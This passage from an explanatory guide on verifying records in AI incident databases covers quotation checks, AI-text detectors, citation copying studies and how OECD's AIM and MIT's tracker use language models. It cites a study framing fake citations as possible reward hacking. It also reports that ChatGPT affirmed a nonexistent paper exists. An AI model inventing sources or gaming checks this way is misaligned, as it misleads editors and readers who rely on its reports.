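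| Nurse Helen Marsh: "It's a menace, and we warned them." | No trace in either source or elsewhere, and no reply from the newspaper | Nothing about a warning from staff |

The second quotation is a distorted detail because it turns a delay into a cancellation and "some patients" into everyone. The editor can use the chief executive's words from the recording but not the newspaper's version, even with "reportedly" in front of it, because the editor now knows that version is wrong.

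The editor needs to be more careful with the nurse's quotation, because she may have spoken to the reporter by phone, in which case no published original would exist. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the quotation was fabricated or that the nurse doesn't exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar problem with software. An automatic citation check agreed with human judgements on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish works that didn't exist from works missing from its sources. The editor can ask the newspaper how it obtained the quotation and, if the answer matters to the record, add a dated note that the staff warning remains untraced.

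The finished description might read: "On 2 March, a hospital's AI scheduling tool moved forty appointments to later dates. Some patients did not receive a letter about the change, according to the chief executive. The hospital apologised." The first sentence needs no "allegedly", because the hospital admits the event. The hospital's statement should be the baseline report. If the editor also attaches the newspaper article, the database must store all three of its quotations as printed, so anyone who reads only the article will still see the false quotation.

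### The 60-second check and AI-assisted editing

Before publishing, AIID's editors run through a list that Atherton and McGregor call the 60-second check. They confirm that:

- the stored title, author, date, address and text match the source;
- the record describes a specific event in which AI played a necessary part and the harm went beyond ordinary friction;
- the title is cautious and distinguishable from others, and the description covers the event, the AI's role and the harm;
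- nobody has mistaken a later lawsuit, correction or article for a new event;
- names and systems are in the right fields;
- the notes record any uncertainty that another editor could not reconstruct.

Finally, the editor checks whether a reader new to the story could understand the title and opening. If the date or attribution is disputed, or the source is incomplete, the editor must stop and use the detailed rules.

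A minute is enough to catch clerical errors. But an editor who relied on the newspaper article could write that the hospital's AI cancelled forty appointments and still pass every item on the list, because the list only requires checking the record against the article, not the article against its sources. In this example, AIID's preference for primary documents protects against errors better than its final check does.

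The guide's rules for AI-assisted editing share this limit. Editors must open the source behind anything a model supplies, reread the record against the baseline report, and separate reported facts from their own inferences. They must also search for an incident under likely aliases before accepting a tool's output that it is missing from the database. Atherton and McGregor disclose that they used generative AI to help research, draft and revise the guide, and state that they reviewed the text and remain responsible for it.

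### What software can check

Programs are reliable at narrow comparisons, such as finding an exact string of words, testing whether a link opens, and flagging a page whose archive copy is older than its stated date. These checks need no language model and give the same result every time. AI systems are much less dependable at judging whether a passage supports a claim. None of the tests below used incident reports, but the tests on legal citations involve a similar task.

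Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and had AI models look for them. The best, a GPT-5 agent with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten flags were false alarms. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations but 52.8% of wrong page references. The altered quotations had one or two words replaced by synonyms. An ordinary text search would catch every such change if it had the full court opinion. Some of the agent's failures happened because it couldn't access such texts.

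Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of a cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. When he substituted an unrelated case, the 14 model setups caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions, because they tended to accept any passage on the same topic. Setups that caught more errors often rejected more valid citations too. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions but rejected 35% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 4% and caught the fewest wrong pages. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so current rates may be better. Incident editors should still expect models to make this kind of mistake, such as accepting a regulator's notice as evidence that software caused a crash when the notice discusses the crash but doesn't blame the software.

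General fact-checking systems must also find the evidence, and this is where they lose the most accuracy. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when the systems used evidence chosen by people instead of evidence they had retrieved themselves. The system that did best on scientific claims scored 0.70 out of 1 on those claims but 0.31 on climate claims from social media. The study tested older open models and contest entries that had to run on limited hardware, not the strongest systems available.

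Systems that win fact-checking contests also make many errors. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes the 2025 winner, which scored 0.33 and took 54 seconds per claim. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on claims that combine images and text, in which the winner scored 0.5455. That contest gave credit for a correct verdict only if the system had also found adequate evidence. Incident editors could sensibly apply the same rule, because a link and a passage save them time, while a bare "true" or "false" gives them nothing to check.

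### What AI-text detectors can and cannot add

An AI-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a passage. The best detectors now rarely flag older human writing as AI-generated. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human-written documents, and it flagged none. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, flagged one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 control web pages, but caught only 71% of AI text in languages other than English.

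Error rates are harder to establish for recent writing, because nobody knows for certain whether a person or an AI wrote it. Desai and colleagues tested leading models on news articles published after the models' release and found that they flagged 0.5% to 5% of those that Pangram classified as human-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that two commercial detectors flagged no research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 9% and 15% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the later abstracts may have been written with AI, so these are not confirmed false positives.

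Human writing edited by AI is also hard to classify. Karr and colleagues had a model polish human-written abstracts, and the detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the results. The researchers call these edits light, but they had asked the model to rewrite the prose, not just fix the grammar. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI-written and AI-edited versions after a tool designed to disguise AI writing had processed them. Counting uncertain results as signs of AI use makes false accusations more likely. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that the detector GPTZero's false-positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when researchers included "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results.

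Whether AI wrote an article is a poor guide to its accuracy. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,507 US newspaper articles from summer 2025, and it labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 90.9% as human-written. They then checked 100 articles from each group by hand and found false claims in 41% of those labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human-written. If those rates held across the whole collection, about two-thirds of the faulty articles in the two groups would be labelled human-written, because that group is much larger. At those rates, an editor who rejected every article labelled AI-generated would miss most of the faulty articles and discard many in which a similar check would find no false claims.

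Detectors can't vet ordinary quotations either. Russell and colleagues tested only quotations longer than about 50 words, because Pangram is less reliable on short passages. A real quotation may also be AI-written, if a press office used a chatbot to prepare it. It's reasonable to check flagged articles sooner, but a flag isn't grounds for rejecting an article or for stating in a record that AI wrote it. Employees of Pangram's maker co-wrote both the newspaper study and the study by Desai and colleagues, another reason to treat the results with some care.

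### How long the checks take and which to keep

Atherton and McGregor do not say how long a full check takes. The figures below are rough estimates, not measurements, for a short English-language article with three quotations and a public primary document.

| Step | Minutes | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open the source and save a copy | 2–3 | Save the page and compare it with the stored text |
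| Find the primary document | 3–10 | Suggest links |
| Match three quotations | 3–12 | Search for exact and near matches |
| Confirm the date | 1–3 | Flag conflicting dates |
| Confirm AI involvement and harm | 2–5 | Point to relevant passages |
| Word the claim and run the final check | 4–6 | Flag missing fields |
| **Total** | **15–39** | |

Waiting for a newspaper to answer a question could add days to a check but little work. At AIID's pace from May through July 2026, full checks on every report would take roughly 11 to 30 hours a week, which is a lot for such a small team. Full checks on baseline reports alone would take about 3 to 7 hours a week.

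A small team should therefore open and save every report but apply the full procedure only to the baseline report and any other source that supplies a fact for the record. It can skip automated verdicts and detector scores. It can also leave colourful quotations untraced if the record doesn't use them, although an exact search takes only seconds once the primary document is open. Some false quotations will then remain in the stored reports. If a quotation fails the check, the editor should check every fact taken from that article, because *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found that hallucinations tended to cluster in the same answers.

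## Telling independent reports from copies

After checking the baseline report, an editor usually finds other articles that make the same claim. If five outlets report it but four of them rewrote the fifth's article, all five articles depend on one reporter's notes, and a false quotation in those notes appears in all five. A reader who sees five outlets listed under a record will probably still trust it more than a record with one.

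Articles can share a source without copying each other. The three articles attached to the Sullivan & Cromwell record come from different newsrooms with good reputations, but all three report the same apology to the same judge, so they are close to a single source on what the firm admitted.

In their guide, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to consider a source's independence, meaning whether it is the alleged developer, deployer, harmed party, regulator, opposing party or a journalist. This tests for self-interest, so two newspapers with no stake in the event would both pass even if one had rewritten the other's article. Atherton and McGregor also advise against piling up "redundant syndications", which requires editors to work out where each article got its facts.

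### What a copy adds to the evidence

An editor can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each independent report should raise confidence in a claim. Suppose the editor initially gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The first report multiplies the odds by 5, to 1.25 to 1, or about 56%. If two more reporters investigate separately and reach the same conclusion, each of their reports multiplies the odds by 5 again.

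An outlet that rewrites the first article without checking it would publish the same thing whether the claim was true or false, so its article doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. Many outlets do some checking. If an outlet always repeats a true claim but would discover and drop a false one half the time, its article doubles those odds.

| What the editor has | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
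|---|---|---|---|
| One report | ¼ × 5 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| One report and two unchecked copies | ¼ × 5 × 1 × 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| One report and two partly checked rewrites | ¼ × 5 × 2 × 2 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Three independent reports | ¼ × 5 × 5 × 5 | 31.25 to 1 | 97% |

The probability is still 56% with nine unchecked copies instead of two. An editor who mistook all ten articles for independent reports would calculate odds of more than two million to one.

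The starting odds and the factor of 5 are made up, and nobody has measured either for incident reports. The calculation also holds only if independent reporters don't share a source of error. Three reporters who separately interview the same mistaken spokesman will all repeat his mistake, even though they haven't copied one another.

### Tracing a claim to its first appearance

To count independent sources, the editor traces one claim back from article to article. The claim must be specific because the same article can contain original reporting on one point and copied reporting on another.

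1. Write the claim as a single sentence, including any unusual number, name or phrase.
2. For each article, note the time of publication and where the article credits the claim: a link, a phrase such as "according to", or a news agency's name in the byline.
3. Open the credited source, find the claim there, and repeat until the trail stops.
4. If an article credits nobody, search for the claim's distinctive words and look at the earliest results. Check their dates in a web archive.
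5. Record how each trail ends, then group the articles that end in the same place.

A trail of sources can end in first-hand evidence, such as a document, a recording or a named witness. It can also end in an article that gives no source, or in a source that doesn't contain the claim. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* studied two often-repeated claims about irrigation, one about food and one about water. The researchers mapped 764 documents for the food claim and 2,926 for the water claim, drew an arrow from each document to the one it cited, and calculated how many trails ended at a document that gave no source ("no citation") or didn't contain the claim ("no claim"). An incident editor can map ten articles this way on paper.

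Suppose ten articles now report that the imaginary hospital's AI cancelled forty appointments. The first was the local newspaper's story, which contained the misquotation. Five more are syndicated copies of that story, two are rewrites that name no source, and one links to a rewrite. All nine trace back to a quotation that the editor already knows is wrong. The tenth quotes a patient who received a cancellation notice, which is new evidence, but only about one appointment.

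The hospital's written statement and the recording of its board meeting both describe a delay, but they aren't fully independent because the hospital's managers are the source of both. A patient's letter showing the old and new dates would add more evidence than a second press release.

### How often people copy without checking

*Citation mutation* occurs when a claim or reference changes as people copy it from one another without checking the original. Most research on it looks at scientific papers, where numbered references make copying visible. The studies below did not examine incident records or the news articles attached to them, so the percentages may not apply there, although the mechanisms probably do.

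In *Read before you cite!*, from the early 2000s, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how many people read the papers they cite. Their main example was a 1973 physics paper with 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

Someone who types a reference from the original may make a mistake, but is unlikely to make exactly the same mistake as a stranger. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore count everyone who repeated an existing misprint as a copier. That accounts for 196 − 45 = 151 of the people who printed an error. The remaining 45 each introduced a new misprint. Since nothing shows that they hadn't seen the original, the method presumes them innocent and counts them as readers. The share of readers is then the number of distinct misprints divided by the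 total number:

45 ÷ 196 ≈ 0.23

This is an upper limit, because some of the 45 probably copied a correct reference and mistyped it. To allow for that, Simkin and Roychowdhury built a simple model. Each new citer finds the reference in an earlier paper, then either consults the original, with probability *R*, or copies what the earlier paper printed. In both cases the citer may add a new misprint. If *N* is the number of citations, *T* the total number of misprints and *D* the number of distinct ones, the model gives:

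*R* = (*D* ÷ *T*) × (*N* − *T*) ÷ (*N* − *D*) ≈ 0.22

This formula assumes that the proportion of misprinted citations has stabilized. When the researchers started the model from a single correct citation, *R* fell to 0.17. Their main estimate is that only about 20% of citers read the original, counting even those who took the reference from a trusted database without opening the paper.

### Objections to the misprint estimate

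A scientist could read a paper and still copy the reference from someone else's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the error. This reply is fair for someone who looks the paper up while writing, but weaker for someone who read it years earlier or reuses a personal list of references. A scientist who mistyped a page number once and pasted the reference into ten papers would count as a reader once and a copier nine times.

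Two people are also more likely to make the same misprint by chance than "Read Before You Cite!" assumes. The paper gives 10,000 ways to misprint one digit of a four-digit page number, but there are only 36, because each of the four digits can take nine wrong values. Some misprints are also more common than others, which makes chance matches more likely still. Counting these matches as copies overstates how often people copy, although chance is unlikely to explain 78 identical errors.

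Misprinted citations are also not a typical sample. In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that people whose citations contain misprints are less likely to have read the original than people who cite it in general, and they adjust for this. The 1973 paper was also unusually famous, though they write that the misprints for a dozen other papers look much the same.

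A more direct test gave a much lower figure. Broadus examined 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. Only 34 of them (23%) repeated the book's error. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, suggests that many of the other authors had copied from a third source. That may be so, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a correctly copied reference looks just like one that somebody checked. The paper also mentions a supporting study in which six of seven papers appeared to have copied a quotation, but that sample is too small to settle much.

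The 20% figure is therefore a rough estimate, but an incident editor doesn't need it. The editor needs only the much stronger observation it is based on, that when many texts share an unusual error, most of them did not get it from the original.

### How copying turned a weak claim into a fact

Copying can change a claim as well as its reference. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that β amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected every English-language paper on the subject in the PubMed index, found 242 that discussed the belief, and mapped the 675 citations used to support their statements about it.

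Ten papers in the network presented experimental data on the central claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total and reported no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the other seven. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten.

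Review articles did much to spread the belief. Greenberg counted 220,553 citation paths, or chains of citations from one paper to the next, that supported it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold while the number of paths rose 777-fold. A reader in 2007 would have met the claim nearly everywhere, yet 95% of the paths ran through four reviews by a single research group, none of which contained new data.

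Citations also made claims sound more certain. One paper suggested that protein deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations supporting claims about this sequence, nine were to papers that didn't discuss it. Three papers cited another study as confirming the belief, although it had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Over the next ten years, those three citations led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

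Greenberg's analysis shows that confidence in the belief went well beyond the data, but it included no experiments on whether the belief is true. It also covers a single belief, which Greenberg chose. Classifying citations takes judgement, and a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in research on surgically removing tumours that have spread to the lungs. It mapped 51 studies and found heavy citation among authors who believed in the operation, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received two citations.

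### The 1980 letter about opioids

A better-known case began in 1980 with a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which Jane Porter and Hershel Jick wrote that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received opioids. Their data covered 39,946 inpatients, about a third of whom had been given these drugs, as Becker explains in a *BMJ* editorial. The letter had no information on people who took opioids for months at home.

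In 2017 a team including the drug-safety researcher David Juurlink examined every citation of the letter up to March of that year. Two reviewers independently judged how each of the 608 citing texts described the letter. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72% cited it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Annual citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the painkiller OxyContin entered the market.

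WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets* reports that Juurlink and his co-authors believe these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing prescribers' worries about addiction. Their count can't establish that, because it measures what authors wrote and not why doctors prescribed. But it shows how easily a claim can lose its qualifications when others repeat it. Most of the citing authors dropped the words "in hospital", which turned a finding about short, supervised treatment into one about opioids in general. An incident record can go wrong in the same way when an article repeats a claim but leaves out "in a test environment" or "according to the plaintiff".

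### How often a cited source fails to support the claim

Dozens of smaller studies have checked references in medical papers against their sources. Researchers look for "quotation errors", in which an author attributes a claim to a source that doesn't support it, with or without quotation marks. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A major one might be citing a source for a statement about a condition the source never mentions.

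*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error, including 11.9% with a major one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated lower rates, 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones.

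The drop doesn't mean that authors became more careful. Some older studies reported how many references they checked but not how many times the papers quoted them, so in 2025 Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing numbers. With the same correction, the 28 earlier studies had a total error rate of 17.0%, nearly identical to the new rate. They found no trend over time in quotations published from 1984 to 2022. Individual studies varied widely, and a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

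The quotations end in 2022, so these rates describe people working almost entirely without chatbots. They also cover only one step, from source to citing paper. If each step in a chain of copies had an independent 8% chance of introducing a major error, a claim would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one after three steps. This is only an illustration, since error rates for news rewrites may differ from those for medical papers, but it is a good reason to cite the first report in a chain rather than the last.

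### Circular sourcing

Sometimes reports trace back to each other rather than to an original source. Someone adds an unsourced statement to Wikipedia, a journalist repeats it without crediting Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the journalist's article as the source, so anyone who checks the statement finds a reference to a news outlet. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, calls this "citogenesis", a word associated with the webcomic *xkcd*, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

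Comparing dates can reveal circular sourcing. Wikipedia keeps past versions of its pages, so an editor can find when a sentence first appeared and check that against the publication date of the article cited for it. If the sentence was on Wikipedia first, the article can't be its original source and may well have copied it.

News articles that draw on an incident database can also be mistaken for independent confirmation of its records. Journalists already use AIID's records, as TechRound did for its count of 2025 cases. If a reporter copied a wrong date from a record and an AIID editor later attached the article to that record as an additional report, the date would appear to have outside confirmation. Before counting a later article as support, the editor should check whether it links to the database or repeats the record's wording.

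### References that AI invented and people copied

AI tools now introduce references to papers that never existed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and one archive of journal articles. Even before chatbots, some references matched nothing in the databases because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the later rise to invented references. They estimated that there were about 147,000 invented references in 2025, most of them in papers that had only a few among genuine ones.

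Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after editing and publication. This figure only covers references that stayed in the same paper. The evidence for copying between papers comes from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. When it finds a reference that it can't match to a document, it can create an entry marked "citation" from the reference alone. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries for publications that don't exist.

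In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain that they counted a reference that existed only as a citation entry as genuine if it had at least three citations. This keeps real but obscure works from being classed as invented. It also means that an invented paper passes as real if enough people copy it, so the study probably undercounts the invented papers that were copied most.

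The scale remains uncertain. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* describes an audit in *The Lancet* that flagged 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in an archive of biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in 370 in the same archive for August 2025. The *Lancet* figure is an average that includes 2023, when invented references were rarer, and its researchers counted individual fabrications instead of estimating a rise above a baseline. Those differences may not explain the whole gap, but both studies found a steep increase.

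The spread of one invented reference is well documented. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how the education researcher Ben Williamson was editing a journal in December 2025 when a submitted paper cited an article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". "Zombie citation" originally meant a reference to a retracted paper, but here it means a reference to a paper that never existed. Tay looked into a non-existent paper credited to Williamson and a colleague, Nelli Piattoeva, and found that it had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a web page from another journal, which only cited the same non-existent paper.

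AI may not have created the false reference. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and people could have produced it by confusing two real works. But Tay also notes that those papers come from poor-quality sources, so their dates may be wrong. Whatever its origin, each copy made the reference look more real to the next person or program that searched for it.

Investigators can also mistake a damaged reference for an invented one. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes references with the correct authors, journal, volume and page numbers but the wrong title. Data School contacted some of the researchers and found that the cause was often technical, such as an error in reference-management software, and it left these cases out of its count. These references resemble distorted details, while a reference that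 matches no publication in any respect resembles a fabricated detail.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem is probably worse in journalism, where there is no index of factual claims. They didn't measure journalism, but their argument is sound as far as detection goes. A librarian can show that a paper doesn't exist by searching a few databases and the journal's own contents page, while the editor who couldn't trace the hospital's nurse had no comparable records to search.

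### Syndicated stories and AI rewrites

News organisations have long copied one another, often by agreement. A news agency sells one story to many outlets, which may each add a headline and cut a few paragraphs. Newspapers under one owner also share articles. In both cases, many outlets publish one reporter's work. These copies are fairly easy to recognise because the text is nearly identical and the agency's name usually appears in the byline or at the end.

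An AI rewrite is harder to recognise than a direct copy. A language model can keep the facts of a story while changing nearly every sentence, so a search for matching phrases may find nothing. The operator can also leave out the link to the original, and the model can add new errors.

Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, investigated Brown Brothers Media, which buys established online publications and fills them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. They also found fake writers and plagiarism. In 2025 the company boasted of more than 50 million page views a month, which outsiders can't easily verify. Because the company buys sites already known for covering space, parenting or business, an editor who recognises a publication's name can't assume that its old staff still write it.

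One original article can therefore become dozens within a day. This matters especially for databases that gather articles automatically. AIM, for example, takes a majority vote among articles, so nine copies of a mistake would outvote one careful report. For AIID, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to attach a further article to an existing record if it adds something new, such as important facts, an official reply, a primary document or a markedly different viewpoint. A pure rewrite adds nothing new, so the editor can leave it out.

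### Signs that one article copied another

Shared errors are the best sign that reports are not independent, as with the misprints Simkin and Roychowdhury studied. If a hospital moved forty appointments, accurate reporters will agree on that number without copying, but they are unlikely to all write fourteen by chance, or to misspell the chief executive's name in the same way. When two articles share an odd mistake, the editor should assume a common source until there is evidence otherwise. Articles that all leave out the same important qualifier, as most texts citing the opioid letter did, may also share a source.

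Two reports are unlikely to share the same run of eight or ten ordinary words by chance, but both reporters may have taken it from a press release. The editor should search for the phrase in the company's or agency's own statements before concluding that one newspaper copied the other. Either way, the phrase has only one origin. Matching quotations are weaker evidence of copying, because two reporters at the same press conference should quote the same words. Copying is more likely if both shorten a long answer at the same points.

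The lack of any new source is the easiest sign of copying to check and the one most likely to survive an AI rewrite. The editor lists the interviews, documents, photographs and first-hand observations in each article. If the later article has no source that the earlier one lacked, it should not make the editor more confident in the account, however different its wording. Some reporters confirm a story without describing how, so emailing the newsroom can occasionally reveal that an apparent copy is an independent report. Until a reply comes, the editor can count the two articles as one report and note in the record which appeared first.

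## Using language models to build records and measuring their errors

An editor can trace sources carefully for a few articles a day, but Event Registry, the news-tracking service that supplies AIM, processes more than 150,000. AIM's language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events from this stream each day. In December 2026, OECD listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards in AIM. OECD's account of the process includes no step where a person reads the articles or the finished entry.

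### How AIM builds an entry

OECD introduced the current method in November 2024. Its methodology page, as it stood in September 2025, describes five steps:

1. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into a cluster, which it calls an event. AIM retrieves events tagged with concepts such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car".
2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to AI incidents and hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
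3. The same models classify each article from its own text. The event then takes the most common label among its articles.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and tags from three articles by different outlets. AIM chooses them by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning to the new one, and o3-mini judges whether any of them belong with it. If none do, AIM creates a new entry.

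This description is incomplete or out of date in at least one respect. OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an AIM entry from June, labels many articles "Complementary Information", a class for background and policy responses. The methodology page doesn't mention this class. The models may also have changed.

Ledford (2025) explains in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* that AIM used to take each headline and summary from a single article, the one whose outlet had the most web traffic. The new method uses three articles, so a model can detect contradictions between them, provided they don't all depend on one reporter. OECD was still applying this method to its older entries when it wrote the methodology page.

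### Where errors enter and where they stay

An event that the models wrongly reject in the second step never appears in AIM, so users can't notice the mistake. The OECD says in one place that AIM keeps about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it keeps about 30. With either figure, the models reject at least 97% of the events they read. If 1% of those rejections were wrong, AIM would miss roughly ten events a day.

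The June 2026 entry shows how inconsistent the article labels can be. Of the first 28 articles, 17 are labelled "AI Hazard" and 11 "Complementary Information". Two Portuguese-language sites, UOL and Terra, ran articles under the same headline about the US government letting Anthropic release its Mythos model to some American companies. UOL's article is labelled complementary information and Terra's a hazard. Two Turkish sites also shared a headline and received different labels. The texts under those headlines may differ, but probably not by enough to justify different labels. The entry is labelled "AI hazard" by majority vote, and a user who reads only that label won't see how close the vote was.

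Majority voting can also favour outdated reports. Suppose three articles report that a hospital's scheduling tool might endanger patients, and two days later a fourth reports that a patient was injured. The fourth article has the best information, but a majority vote would still classify the event as a hazard.

In the fourth step, a model can produce a false summary from accurate articles. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) reproduce two AIID reports about a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated; according to the other, 24 were sent to hospital. Both can be true, but a model that merged them into "54 workers hospitalised" would introduce an error that neither newspaper printed.

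Such a mistake can stay in the entry because OECD generates the summary and tags only once, when it adds the event to AIM. Articles keep arriving for up to four days, but the summary doesn't change. If an outlet removes a false quotation the next morning, the entry can still contain it. The error can also affect other entries, since the fifth step compares new events with existing summaries, not with the articles behind them.

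The June 2026 entry has a milder problem of this kind. Its summary describes restrictions on models from OpenAI and Anthropic but leaves out that, according to several attached articles, the government had just loosened the restrictions on Anthropic.

Russo and colleagues tested software on matching reports to the right AIID incident, a task close to AIM's fifth step. They used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. The best model put the right incident among its first three suggestions 98% of the time when it used both titles and descriptions, and 77% of the time with titles alone. An older keyword method reached 58%. When the researchers trained the model on progressively more reports in date order, the rate ranged from 88% to 95%. Finding similar entries is therefore probably not AIM's main weakness. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test didn't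 measure how often software would attach a new event to an old incident by mistake.

The OECD warns that articles published after the four-day window are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Lawsuits, investigations and corrections often take much longer than that. The dismissal at Ars Technica came about two weeks after the story, which may be why AIM's entry has the dismissal in its title.

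AIM also stores *composite narratives*, articles about a pattern or trend that a database treats as one event. An entry dated 1 December 2026 is titled "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI", which describes a prediction rather than an event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 AIM entries for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, three individual cases remained.

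OECD's methodology page gives no accuracy figure for any of the five steps, but a simple calculation shows how small error rates can add up. Suppose each step is right for 98% of records, errors at one step are independent of errors at the others, and no later step repairs them. The share of records with no error is then:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

About one record in ten would contain an error. If the errors all fell on the same records, 98% of records would be correct, and if no record had more than one error, 90% would be. A badly written article probably causes errors at several steps, so the real share of correct records would be somewhere in between.

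### Tools that classify existing records

MIT's AI Incident Tracker starts from AIID's records, so human editors have already decided what counts as an incident and which reports belong to it. Mylius, who built the tracker, explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that it calls a Claude model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns risk categories. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list from the first call, because Mylius found that commentary in the articles led to wrong classifications. But if the first call adds a harm that no article mentions, the second will rate it without the text that would expose the mistake.

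The tool stores a short reason for every decision and a rating of whether the reports contained enough information. Mylius could usually see from the reasons where a classification had gone wrong. However, the model wrote the reasons and may have included details that aren't in the articles, so they can't be treated as evidence. AIM stores reasons too. In the June 2026 entry, the reason for the whole event repeats the reason for one of its articles word for word, so it doesn't explain why the other articles received different labels.

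Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. In June 2026, MIT ran a more formal test on ten AIID incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified each incident separately under five schemes, then discussed their differences and settled on joint answers. MIT compared eight models' answers with these joint answers. On three of the schemes, several models agreed with the joint answers at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

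That comparison favours the models because the reviewers' discussion should have removed some of the mistakes both made in their first answers, making the joint answers easier to match. A fairer test would compare the models and new reviewers with the same joint answers.

On the fourth scheme, the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models at first agreed with the joint answers less often than chance would predict. After MIT rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human baseline on all five schemes. But MIT developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so they may work less well on others. It plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check this. With only ten incidents, one changed answer also moves a score by ten percentage points.

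Mengesha and colleagues built a narrower program that uses a model to check whether each AIID incident involves the right kind of subject, such as a self-driving car, and the right kind of harmful event. The model labels each criterion true, false or indeterminate, and estimates how many times the harm occurred. The researchers compared its output with the judgments of three people for injuries involving self-driving cars and four people for chatbots and self-harm. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, a score that is 0 when two raters agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

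| Judgement | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cars: right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Cars: right event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Cars: both right | 0.56 | 0.69 |
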